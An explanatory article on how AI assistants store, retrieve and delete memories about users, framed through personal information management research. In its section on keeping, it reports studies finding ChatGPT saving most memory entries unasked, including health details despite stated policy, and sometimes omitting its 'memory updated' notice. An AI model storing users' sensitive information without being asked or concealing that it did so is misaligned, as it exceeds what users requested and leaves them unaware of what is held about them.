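# Keeping, re-finding and deleting what an AI assistant remembers about its user

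## Background: personal information management and assistant memory

Personal information management (PIM) is the practice of acquiring, keeping, organising, re-finding and discarding information for one's own use, and the academic study of that practice. It usually concerns email, folders of documents, photographs, bookmarks and paper files. Since 2024, AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot have added a new kind of collection by storing facts about their users and the text of past conversations, which they draw on in later ones. Assistant memory is all the information outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training) that an assistant can carry from one conversation to the next.

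An assistant's memory holds much the same things as a desk drawer or an inbox, such as a deadline, a friend's address or a letter from a doctor. But a person who files a letter has decided to keep it, chosen where to put it, and will later have to remember where that was. An assistant can do all of this without being asked, and its user may never find out.

### The field and its terms

The computer scientist Alan Dix (2024), in *The future of PIM*, dates the field of personal information management (PIM) to the 1980s and a 1988 paper by Mark Lansdale. Personal computers were then spreading through offices, and researchers wanted to know how people coped with the information that accumulated on them. The field built partly on earlier research into paper documents, including Thomas Malone's 1983 study of how office workers arranged their desks, which distinguished "filing" from "piling". A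 community of PIM researchers formed only later, around a session at a 2004 conference on human–computer interaction and a 2005 workshop in Seattle. William Jones, one of its central figures, described the aim as "keeping found things found".

Jones treats PIM as maintaining a mapping between information and need. Keeping goes from information to a possible future need. For example, someone comes across a train timetable, judges that it may be useful next month, and stores it. Finding goes from a present need to information that meets it. Re-finding means finding information the person has seen before. Someone re-finding a letter can use clues such as roughly when it came, who sent it, and what the first page looked like, whereas someone who has never seen an item may not know it exists.

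The rest is upkeep of the collection as a whole, which covers organising, maintaining (correcting what is out of date and making backups) and discarding. Jones calls these meta-level activities, and he includes managing privacy, which means deciding who can see what. Steve Whittaker, another researcher in the field, divides personal information management into a cycle of keeping, managing and exploiting, where exploiting means retrieving the information and using it. These stages depend on one another. A person who keeps too much information has more to manage and has a harder time exploiting it later.

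None of these schemes was designed with an assistant in mind, and some standard definitions of PIM fit an assistant better than others. Dix quotes three. Jones's 2010 definition lists only activities, "finding, keeping, organising, and maintaining information", all of which software could perform. Ofer Bergman and Whittaker wrote in 2016 of individuals who "curate their personal data in order to reaccess that data later". On that wording, an assistant that files notes about its user is not doing PIM, because the individual curates nothing. Jones and Jaime Teevan's 2007 definition includes the activities by which people "control the distribution of information items", which gives the user a role even when software does all the filing.

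People have understandable reasons to let an assistant do their filing. Dix reports that people in field studies apologise for the state of their files almost as soon as the researcher arrives. He also argues that hardly anyone manages information for its own sake. People want to catch the train or see the right doctor, and they put up with folders to do so.

### How a conversation reaches the next one

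A chatbot's language model consists of a very large number of weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text. Chatting with the model does not change them. Apart from the weights, the model can use only its context window, which is the text it reads before replying. That text normally includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. When a new conversation starts, the window contains nothing from the old one unless other software adds it.

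An assistant's memory feature is software separate from the model. During or after a conversation, it saves some text to a database. In a later conversation, it selects some of the saved text and adds it to the context window, where the model reads it along with everything else.

The first version of memory in ChatGPT shows the mechanism in its simplest form. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison found that OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio", a design he called "delightfully simple". To save a sentence, the model sent it to the tool in a message. The saved sentences then appeared in the model's context in future conversations.

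A short list fits in the context window, but larger stores need a search step, because several years of conversations may not fit and most of them would be irrelevant. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. Some systems match keywords. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that "seizure" and "epilepsy" lie close together even though a keyword search for one would miss the other. Others follow links in a graph of people, places and events, or combine these methods. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude searches past chats by retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching stored text and adding it to what the model reads. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer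 questions* (2026) describes Google's Gemini as surfacing only the most relevant information when a request calls for it.

A stored fact affects the reply only if the search selects it, however carefully the user recorded it. Once selected, it can also influence an answer on a quite different subject. The store would still be needed with a larger context window because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a larger window helps the model recall things within a session, but its contents do not carry over automatically to the next.

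Training is a separate, slower route. A developer may later use conversations to train new versions of its models. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), Google's announcement of a feature that connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps, gives an example in which Gemini found a number plate in one of Woodward's photographs and used it in a reply. According to Woodward, Google does not train the model directly on the photograph, but it does train on things like prompts and replies after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. Deleting text from a database is therefore a different operation from removing its influence on trained weights.

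### Where one sentence can end up

Suppose a user, Ruth, asks an assistant to help her write to her manager about coming off night shifts. She explains that her doctor has just diagnosed her with epilepsy and that lost sleep can trigger seizures. The assistant drafts the email, Ruth sends it, and within a month she has forgotten the conversation. Current products have features that could still be storing her diagnosis in more than one place.

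It is first of all in her chat history, the stored text of past conversations. Unless she used a temporary or "incognito" chat, her own words and the draft email are there in full. On paid plans, Claude can search this history and link to the original chats. ChatGPT can also draw on it, and OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* gives no separate storage limit for what the assistant can reference this way.

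The diagnosis may also be stored in a saved memory, a separate short entry about the user, such as "Ruth has epilepsy and cannot work nights". The assistant may write an entry unasked, or the user can request one. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". When OpenAI first tested memory, however, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from storing health details unless the user explicitly asked, and Claude leaves health out of its memory unless the user switches on a setting for sensitive topics. These limits don't affect the chat history, which keeps Ruth's original message, including the diagnosis.

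Another kind is synthesised memory, a description of the user that the system composes from many conversations and rewrites in the background. OpenAI calls its process "dreaming". The system might combine Ruth's diagnosis with later chats in which she asks about bus routes, because she has stopped driving, and mentions tablets she must take at fixed times. The resulting paragraph could reveal her condition without naming it. Ruth sees a memory summary, a readable overview that may not contain everything the system holds.

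Files and connected apps make up the remaining kind of store. ChatGPT can use documents in the user's Library, its file area, and the contents of services such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Gemini can reach Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search once the user connects them. If the neurologist's letter is in Ruth's inbox, the assistant may be able to read it there, although it had no part in putting it there. (Ruth could also type the diagnosis into ChatGPT's custom instructions, a box for standing guidance. This is the nearest thing in the product to old-fashioned filing, and OpenAI distinguishes it from memory while listing it among the sources that memory can draw on.)

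Ruth's message is the source record, where the diagnosis first entered the store. The draft email, the saved note and the synthesised description are derived records, which the system produced with access to the message. PIM researchers have long treated information fragmentation, the scattering of related items over devices and applications, as a central problem. In their studies, items are scattered mostly because people use many tools, whereas Ruth typed one sentence into one tool and the system produced the other records.

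### From lists of notes to background synthesis

These stores arrived over less than three years. Saved notes, synthesis and connected apps came roughly in that order, and access to old chats was added over the same period. OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT's users on 13 February 2024 (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024) and launched it in April. By September 2024, both free and paying users had it, and ChatGPT had started telling people when it updated a memory. Late that year, Google introduced "Saved Info" for Gemini, which let users ask Gemini to remember certain things about them (Android Central, *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers*). Both products kept lists of notes at this point.

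In 2025 the assistants began to use old conversations directly:

- On 13 February Google let subscribers to Gemini Advanced draw on past chats, a change that Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, presented as the end of "starting over from scratch".
- On 10 April OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's later account of how the feature developed, identifies this as the first version of its background synthesis. Free users got a lighter version in June.
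- By late July Microsoft (2025) listed memory as launched in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, with details inferred from conversations as one of its sources.
- In August Claude gained the ability to refer to past chats, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that Gemini would now learn from them with the setting on by default.
- In the autumn Claude began to keep separate memories for separate projects, which VentureBeat described as a way of keeping client work apart from internal business. Microsoft's consumer Copilot got a memory feature in a release that InfoQ's *Microsoft Copilot Fall Release Includes Collaboration and Personalization Features* (2025) covered.

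During 2026, assistant memory spread to more users and to more of their data. On 14 January, Google let paying users in the United States opt in to connecting Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Until then, according to Google's *Building Personal Intelligence*, people had asked for this material explicitly, for instance by tagging Gmail in a question about a flight. In late February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini's use of past chats was reaching free accounts everywhere except Europe. Free Claude users got memory on 2 March, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also making it easier to import histories from rival chatbots.

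Two redesigns in summer 2026 took assistant memory in opposite directions. On 4 June, OpenAI introduced a much-improved version of dreaming, with a memory summary that users can read and correct (reported the same day by Bonifacic, 2026, in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). The company explained that saved notes had gone stale and had captured little beyond what people expressly asked for. Claude had been writing a summary of its user's conversations every 24 hours. Anthropic (2026) announced that from 10 July individual categorised entries would replace this summary, and that Claude would read and update them during conversations. So there is no agreed form for an assistant's memory, and a user who switches products may find prose in place of a list.

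Microsoft and Google made the latest changes. Microsoft scheduled the general release of personalisation based on chat history in Microsoft 365 Copilot for mid-September to late October 2026, after first planning it for January. On 10 November, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Gemini was also getting a memory summary. The summary sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. According to Google's support page, it is available only to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

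### Whose information, and whose work

Jones lists six ways information can be personal. A person may own it, like the files on a home computer. It may be about the person, like credit and health records, in which case someone else often holds it. It may be directed toward the person, like email and phone calls, or the person may have sent or posted it. It may be something the person has experienced, such as a web page read last week. Finally, it may be relevant to the person, including things the person does not know about but should.

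Ruth's message about her diagnosis is sent by her, about her and experienced by her, and the draft email that came back was directed toward her. The saved note is also about her, but she did not write it, and if she never opens the memory settings, she has not experienced it either. She would then have to find it for the first time, without the clues that make re-finding easy.

Ownership is harder to settle. Ruth can edit and delete the note, which most people cannot do with a credit file. But the note is stored on the company's machines, and the company's software determines when the model reads it. When a search brings the epilepsy note into a conversation about holiday flights, software is also matching information to need, a task that Jones's account assigns to the person. Some of the stored information is personal to other people too. Dix describes information as lying on a continuum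 from personal to public, with contacts, emails and photographs often shared. Ruth's chat mentions her manager, and Anthropic lists the people in a user's work and life among the things that Claude remembers.

The table sets out the activities of PIM as they look once an assistant holds the store.

| Activity | What it becomes | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | The conversation stays in the chat history; a note or a synthesised description may follow | Mostly the assistant; the user can ask it to remember something |
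| Finding | Stored details shape the search for new information, as when ChatGPT adds a dietary preference to a restaurant search | The assistant, after the user asks a question |
| Re-finding | A search selects stored text and places it in the context window | The assistant, often unasked; the user, by asking for an old chat or opening it |
| Organising | Entries fall into topics or categories | Mostly the assistant; the user can group chats into projects |
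| Maintaining | A background process revises the description, so that a planned trip becomes a past one | The assistant in products with synthesised memory; the user can correct it |
| Discarding | Chats, notes and files each need deleting where they are; a rewrite may also drop details | Mostly the user |

Discarding differs from the other activities. In a paper office, the person who throws a letter away usually filed it and has at least a rough idea of where the copies went. Ruth, by contrast, has to clear out a collection she did not assemble, starting from a conversation she has forgotten.

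## Keeping: who decides what is stored

Ruth never decided to keep a record of her diagnosis. In PIM research, a collection usually begins with that decision. Bruce (2005), in *Personal, anticipated information need*, argued that people build personal collections in anticipation of needs they do not yet have, so keeping anything is a guess about the future. Some of these guesses are easy, and people throw away junk mail and yesterday's weather forecast. The harder decisions are about things that might be useful someday.

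### Two ways to be wrong

In *Finders, keepers?* (2004), Jones treats keeping as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory dates from the 1950s and deals with yes-or-no decisions on ambiguous evidence. Jones illustrates it with the boy who cried wolf, who hears a twig snap and has to shout or stay quiet before he knows whether there is a wolf. If he shouts, he may raise a false alarm, and if he stays quiet, the sheep may get eaten. Someone who comes across a product review similarly has to decide whether to keep it before knowing whether it will be useful. Keeping a review they never use is a false positive, and failing to keep one that would have helped is a miss.

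After a miss, the person has to spend time looking for the information again, and may not find it or may forget that it exists. A false positive takes time to file and adds clutter that hides more useful things. Jones adds an emotional effect, the feeling of not being in control of one's own information. A letter in the wrong folder has the effects of both errors, since it clutters one folder and is missing from another.

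Jones sets out these outcomes in a table without numbers, but basic decision theory turns the table into a rule. Let p be the chance that the person will need the information later, M the cost of a miss, and F the cost of keeping the information needlessly. Not keeping it has an expected cost of pM. Keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, if the effort of filing is small enough to ignore. Keeping is therefore the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

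p > F / (M + F)

Suppose Ruth likes aisle seats, and a miss would cause her 10 units of annoyance (M) while a needless note would cause 1 (F). The threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the note is worth keeping even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that she will need it. Now suppose the note records her epilepsy. A relative who shares her computer might see it, or a thief might get into her account, so F is 40. With M still at 10, the threshold rises to 40/50, or 0.8, so the note is worth keeping only if the chance that she will need it is above 80%.

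M may be higher than 10, though, because sensitive facts are often the ones an assistant most needs to know. Advice about medicines or driving could be dangerous if it ignored Ruth's epilepsy. With M at 100, the threshold falls to about 0.29. But the rule also favours keeping too much, because it counts F only when the information turns out to be useless. A leak would hurt Ruth just as much if the note had been useful in the meantime. If 39 of F's 40 units come from the risk of a leak, which she bears whether or not the note is useful, the threshold with M at 100 rises to about 0.4. With M at 10, no chance of later need is high enough to justify keeping the note.

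### When the provider sets the threshold

A person who files her own letters suffers from both kinds of mistake. When an assistant does the filing, its developer in effect chooses the threshold, and the mistakes affect the developer differently. A miss hurts the company too, because users get tired of repeating themselves and may leave. Needless keeping does it little harm. Storage is cheap, and a useless note gets in the user's way less than a useless letter in a drawer would, because a search picks out the entries that seem relevant. Most of what remains in F is exposure, which falls mainly on the user.

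Suppose the company leaves exposure out and sets F at 1 for everything. Under the simple rule, with M at 10, its threshold for Ruth's diagnosis is then 0.09 instead of 0.8. If the chance that she will need the note is 0.3, the company calculates an expected loss of 0.7 from keeping it and 3 from not keeping it, so it keeps the note. On Ruth's figures, the expected loss from keeping it is 28. The difference comes from the value of F, since the company's arithmetic is correct and its estimate of p may be accurate.

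No real company's F is quite that low. A leak can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and the limits OpenAI and Anthropic have placed on storing health details amount to a higher F for sensitive subjects. But those limits apply to whole categories, and people differ in what they consider sensitive. Ruth may be open about her epilepsy and very private about her debts. Estimating p is also harder for software than for her. Jones points out that usually only the user can say what an item is for, and Ruth knows she mentioned her diagnosis just for one email.

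### What ChatGPT saved

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had kept about 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. They recruited the users through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants obtained copies of their ChatGPT data through the right of access in European data protection law and donated them to the study. The researchers searched these files for messages from the "bio" tool confirming a change to memory, and traced each one back to the user message just before it.

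The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users. ChatGPT wrote them during conversations that contained 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages. By their count, users had asked for 84 of the entries (4%), and ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked.

Dash and colleagues detected explicit requests by searching the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". This search misses "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and "from now on, call me Sam", as well as requests made a few messages earlier. It may also miss requests in other languages, since the terms they list are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in another language. It can also count messages that don't ask ChatGPT to remember anything, such as a question about how to save a spreadsheet. The main result still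 holds, because for users to have requested even half of the entries, the search would have had to miss more than nine in every ten requests.

The 96% figure doesn't show that people objected to what ChatGPT saved. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatGPT saved a note based only on the message "I prefer work life balance", and many people would be happy for it to do that.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and 7% as containing data from the special categories, such as health and religion, that the regulation protects more strictly. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had something about their health in memory. These figures are less reliable than the 96%. On a sample of 100 entries, two human annotators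 agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74%. The GDPR also defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which taken literally would cover nearly every note in somebody's account, so the model's labels must reflect a narrower definition.

Even so, the 7% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive details unless the user asks. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 140 entries. If all 84 requests had concerned sensitive data, which is very unlikely, ChatGPT would still have stored more than 50 of these entries without being asked.

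GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the entries, and it agreed with the human annotators on this 93% of the time. Most of this content is less intimate than it sounds, because the researchers counted any reference to a person's mental states, including preferences and goals. These "desires" appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14%, or about 7% of all entries. Some of those would make most people uncomfortable, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

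### How accurate the notes were

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included ChatGPT's own earlier memory entries. When they compared entries only with the message that had triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%. They report the 84% as the share of memories directly grounded in what the user had said, although it measures word overlap.

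Overlap is a weak test of accuracy in any case. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The band's name appears in both, but the user had not said anything about liking it. (The note is probably true, which is another matter.)

The researchers' other test is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have been correct, because ChatGPT had drawn on uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. So most entries were faithful to the conversation, and perhaps one in eleven was doubtful.

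An assistant can be wrong to store a note even when the note is accurate. ChatGPT correctly recorded that one user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". The note summarizes an afternoon's work on an imaginary constitution and is irrelevant to most later conversations. In Ruth's case, accuracy makes the mistake worse, because a false note about her health would at least not disclose her real condition.

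Users still have some influence, because they choose what to type. Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users what an assistant might infer from a message and suggests a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated between 94% and 100% of the new versions, depending on the method, as less closely tied to the user. Rewording works well for questions like this, but it would have helped Ruth less, because she needed an email explaining why she personally could not work nights.

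### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Eighty people recruited through one website are a narrow sample, but a larger study in September 2026 found almost the same thing. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classified 95.36% as automatic and 4.64% as responses to a request.

The two groups of users are almost certainly separate. Zaman and Hoque's participants came through a different recruitment site, Clickworker, and only five of the 80 people in the earlier study lived outside the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The methods are less independent, because both studies searched for trigger words in the message before each update. Zaman and Hoque added phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for typing errors by accepting anything at least 80% similar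 to a phrase on their list. They chose 80% after reading 200 messages, because looser matching caught questions like "do you remember the news?" These changes address two weaknesses of the earlier search, language and spelling, and the result barely changed. Both searches would still miss a request that contains no trigger word.

Zaman and Hoque studied health, and their results need more careful reading. They used Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, to label the entries, and they report health disclosures in 41% of them. But the model also gave 82% of the entries the lowest risk score, which means that the text shares no personal health data. These figures can't both be right, because at least 1,600 entries must have been labelled as health disclosures and also scored as free of health data. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from details such as age and occupation, which make up 62% of the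 supposed disclosures. The researchers meant to count such details only when they gave context to a medical question. A more cautious estimate is the 18% of entries that scored above the minimum. The model rated 3.6% as high or extreme risk.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into permanent traits. They give examples, with identifying details altered, such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The worry is reasonable, because the note has no end date and can outlast the cough. They also claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic details, but their own counts do not support this. The share rated high or extreme risk was about 3.6% for both conversations and memory entries. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory.

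The researchers also tried the feature themselves and found that ChatGPT did not always show its "memory updated" notice when it saved something. A user who relied on the notice would have missed some entries.

### Dreaming

Both studies concern saved memories. OpenAI has since made synthesised memory the default, and Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, the data users can export no longer includes memory entries. Repeating either study on the new system would be difficult.

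Under the old system, keeping happened at an identifiable moment, when the model either sent a sentence to the bio tool or did not. Dreaming has no such moment, because the background process keeps revising its description of the user. It can add a detail next month that it left out this month, provided the chat is still there, and it can drop a detail it included before. Being able to correct both kinds of mistake is an advantage over a list of notes, but it depends on the system keeping the conversations themselves. The product has already stored Ruth's message about her epilepsy before the process determines whether to include the epilepsy in her description.

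In its June 2026 post on dreaming, OpenAI compared the saved memories of 2024, the 2025 combination of saved memories and an early form of dreaming, and the new system, which relies on dreaming alone. It tested whether ChatGPT could recall facts about the user, follow the user's preferences, and account for the passage of time. A recall question might ask what equipment would work with "my photography setup", which ChatGPT can answer well only if it knows which camera the user described in an earlier chat. To test preferences, a vegetarian user might ask for meal ideas. To test the handling of time, a user who has come home from Singapore might ask for a takeaway, and an assistant relying on an outdated note would recommend restaurants in Singapore.

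OpenAI published the scores in charts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reported these figures, though neither gave a 2024 score for staying current:

| What OpenAI tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
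| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, although the new system still failed about a quarter of the questions in which time mattered. All three tests check whether ChatGPT had the right information when it was useful, so they mainly measure misses. In terms of the rule above, OpenAI's evaluation covers M and leaves out most of F. The test of staying current does catch one harm from bad keeping, acting on a fact that is no longer true. But an assistant could score 100% on all three tests while storing any number of true, up-to-date facts that its users would rather it had forgotten.

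### The case for automatic keeping

The argument for letting software decide what to store is that people forget to save things, and what they do save goes out of date. OpenAI made the second point in an FAQ that Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) quotes. Saved memories "relied on users to manually manage updates" and could contradict one another. A list might include both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", with nothing to show which came later.

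The evidence on forgetting is weaker than it first looks. Dash and colleagues found only 84 requests to save something among 80 people, each with at least three months of active use, and 55 of the 80 made none. A memory that depended on requests would have been nearly empty. But these people were using a product that already saved things for them, so they had little reason to ask. Neither study shows how often they would have asked if nothing were saved automatically.

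The complaint about stale lists is convincing, but it is about upkeep. OpenAI now says saved memories depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Its help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". (Its main memory page more accurately adds that ChatGPT may save useful context itself.) If about 95% of entries came without a request, ChatGPT wrote most of the lists that went stale. The old design automated keeping but left users to correct and discard entries. Dreaming sensibly automates much of that work too, but it would be just as useful for a list on which the user had approved every entry, so it does not settle who should decide what is stored.

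Some people do keep things deliberately, and for them the change was a loss. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one participant, who had chosen ChatGPT over Claude in large part because of the old list, described using saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and called the change "really disruptive". This use matched the advice on the help page, which had told users that details from past chats could change over time and that they should use saved memories for anything they always wanted ChatGPT to keep in mind. A background process that selects what is relevant can drop something a user chose to keep, just as easily as it can store something the user didn't want kept. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the old list.

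An assistant could also ask the user. Zaman and Hoque suggest showing a small notice in the conversation when the system saves a health detail, with buttons to undo or edit it, and providing settings that let users rule out whole subjects. Questions are annoying, and users asked about every entry would soon learn to click yes without reading. The invented numbers from earlier can illustrate when asking is worth the annoyance. Suppose a question counts as a loss of 1 unit to the user and the chance of later need is 0.3. For Ruth's aisle seat, saving the note silently has an expected loss of only 0.7, which is less than the loss from asking. For her epilepsy, with M at 10 and F at 40, silent saving has an expected loss of 28, compared with 4, including the interruption, if the assistant asks and she says no.

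## Re-finding: getting back to what was said or stored

A year after her diagnosis, Ruth changes jobs, and her new employer puts her on a rota that includes nights. The rota reminds her of an email she had forgotten, which the assistant helped her write to her old manager, and she would like to use it again. She remembers that it was winter, that she was upset, and that her manager replied the same day, but she can't remember any of the sentences she sent.

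Ruth has seen the email before, but what she remembers about it is poorly suited to a keyword search. In *Towards Memory Supporting Personal Information Management Tools*, Elsweiler, Ruthven and Jones (2007; Christopher Jones, not William) treat failed re-finding as a lapse of memory, since people who remembered everything they once knew about an item would have no trouble getting back to it. They cite psychological research showing that people retain the gist of what they read but lose the exact words, which are all a keyword search can match.

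People quickly forget even their own words. Teevan, Adar and colleagues (2007), in *Information Re-Retrieval*, had 119 volunteers run a web search of their choice, then emailed them within the hour to ask what they had typed. Thirty-six of them (30%) got it wrong. The researchers could match 27 of the 36 answers to the original by ignoring differences such as capital letters and plurals, or by swapping a word. Search software can tolerate errors like these. But Ruth has had a year to forget, and if she types "fits" where the email says "seizures", a plain keyword search will miss it.

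### Where re-finding fails

*Finding and re-finding*, a chapter of William Jones's 2007 book *Keeping Found Things Found*, divides re-finding into steps. A person has to remember to look, recall something that narrows the search, and recognise the item when it turns up. If the task needs several items, the person has to repeat these steps.

Jones illustrates the middle steps with Nancy, who wants an old expenses form so that she can copy its department codes. She first fails to recall that she decided to put all such forms in one folder for reimbursements, and looks in the folder for her Chicago trip instead. When she does open the right folder, she fails to recognize the form because she had saved it in a hurry under its default name, "non-wages funds disbursement request". She concludes that it must be somewhere else.

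Forgetting to look at all is harder to study because there is nothing to observe. Jones describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues asked people to return to web pages they had visited up to six months earlier. They succeeded at least 95% of the time, usually in under a minute. Many had bookmarked the pages but used the bookmarks less than half the time. The 95% figure overstates everyday success because the researchers had told everyone to look. In another study, participants clearing out their bookmarks complained of finding pages that would have been very useful for projects already over.

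Elsweiler and colleagues had 25 people of varied ages and backgrounds record their everyday memory lapses. They distinguish forgetting a past fact from forgetting to do something in the future. Search tools help with the first kind. An assistant with memory can also help with the second, because it can look without being asked. If Ruth had asked only for help with a letter about her new rota, the assistant might have found the old email before she thought of it. In 2007 Jones thought software that could do this with a human assistant's tact was many years away. He also warned that reminders compete for attention, so people find them annoying or learn to ignore them.

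The more items someone needs to find, the more likely a search is to miss at least one. If each item has a 95% chance of turning up, and the chances are independent, all five items in a set will turn up only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This matters little when Ruth wants one email, but much more when she wants every conversation in which she discussed her health.

### Folders, search and small steps

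Organising things now is an obvious way to make them easier to find later, but whether it works seems to depend on the kind of thing.

Teevan, Alvarado and colleagues (2004), in *The Perfect Search Engine Is Not Enough*, interviewed 15 computer science students at MIT about twice a day for five days, asking what they had most recently looked for in their email, files and on the web. The students used keywords in only 39% of their searches. They used them in 34 of the 81 searches for something specific, such as a phone number, although the researchers had expected people to search by keyword when they knew what they wanted. More often the students went to a likely place and worked towards the target in small steps, a strategy the researchers call orienteering. One student, Carla, needed to know where a meeting was. She looked for the email that announced it, because she remembered its folder,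 date and sender.

Some of these searches were for things the students had never seen, so the study isn't purely about re-finding. Fifteen MIT students are also an unusual sample, although they probably use search tools more than most people. The habit continued even when people had better software. Jones informally surveyed people who had installed a desktop search tool, and over 90% said they used it only after looking in the usual places had failed. In 2013 Ofer Bergman and three colleagues reported that people strongly preferred folders to tags for organising files and emails, even though tags let one item sit under several headings.

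People can prefer a method that doesn't work especially well. In *Am I wasting my time organizing email?*, Whittaker, Matthews and colleagues (2011) recorded more than 85,000 re-finding actions by 345 long-term users of an email program that offered folders, tags, search and threads (which group a message with its replies). People who had built complex folders relied on them but were no more successful at finding their messages. Search and threading worked better, though people most often scrolled.

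Second-hand reports of the timings differ. Lifehacker gives an average of 17 seconds for search and 58 for folders, while the productivity writer Chris Bailey gives 66 and 73. These may be different measurements from the same study, perhaps of a single action and of the whole retrieval. In both sets of figures, filing saved no time at retrieval, even before counting the time people spent filing.

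The conflict may arise because a file often has little to identify it beyond the name and place its owner gave it, while an email arrives with a date, a sender, a subject and a thread, so people can find it without having filed it. Old chats are more like emails, since they have dates, plenty of text and usually a title from the assistant. On this evidence, Ruth would gain little from sorting her chats into folders just to find them again, though she might want projects for other reasons. But chats lack one of the best clues in email, a distinctive sender. Carla knew who had sent her message, but all of Ruth's chats are with the same assistant.

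### When the user is looking

ChatGPT and Claude list past conversations in a sidebar with a search box, and both let users group chats into projects. Ruth can scroll back to last winter or search by keyword. On a paid plan, she can also ask Claude in plain words to find a chat and get a link to it.

A user who asks in plain words can use more of what she remembers. "The email to my old manager about shifts, some time last winter" contains a recipient, a topic and a rough date, and the model can turn "last winter" into a range of dates for the search. Remembering that she was upset will help only if she typed something that showed it, and remembering the manager's reply won't help unless she pasted it into the chat or connected her inbox. Jones also noted that people can't always put into words what they are looking for, which limits even a well-trained human assistant.

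That makes the link to the original conversation valuable. In the 2004 interviews, a student called Rachel said she would not have known a file was the right one without seeing the names of the files beside it. An assistant that only produces the text of an email gives Ruth nothing to compare it with. If it also links to the old chat, she can orienteer from there, checking which draft came last and what she had asked the assistant to change.

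*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Cheng and Aflatoony, based on 81 survey responses and 14 interviews, which found that people search their instant messages by trying keywords, scrolling, and looking for landmarks such as dates and images. Chats with an assistant may not work in exactly the same way. They often have fewer images, and the assistant writes much of the text, so a phrase the user half remembers may be the assistant's.

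Without a tool for finding past chats, a model usually can't answer a question like "Where is my food-order chat?" Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026) built a prototype of such a tool in Chat AI, a chat program, and describe it in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*. The prototype gives the model titles, topics, dates and summaries of past chats, along with passages from a keyword search of the messages. The model then replies with links to the conversations. Kunkel and Doosthosseini acknowledge that summaries lose detail and become outdated, and that the keyword search depends on the user's wording. Their position paper proposes how to test whether such a tool helps users, but the benefit hasn't been shown yet.

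### When the assistant is looking

Most retrieval from an assistant's memory happens without the user looking for anything. The search software works only from the stored text, the dates and whatever the user has just typed, whereas a person hunting for an old chat can also remember the time around it and recognise the right item. The software ranks the candidates and typically passes the top few to the model, so if the relevant email comes sixth and the cut-off is five, the model replies as though the email did not exist.

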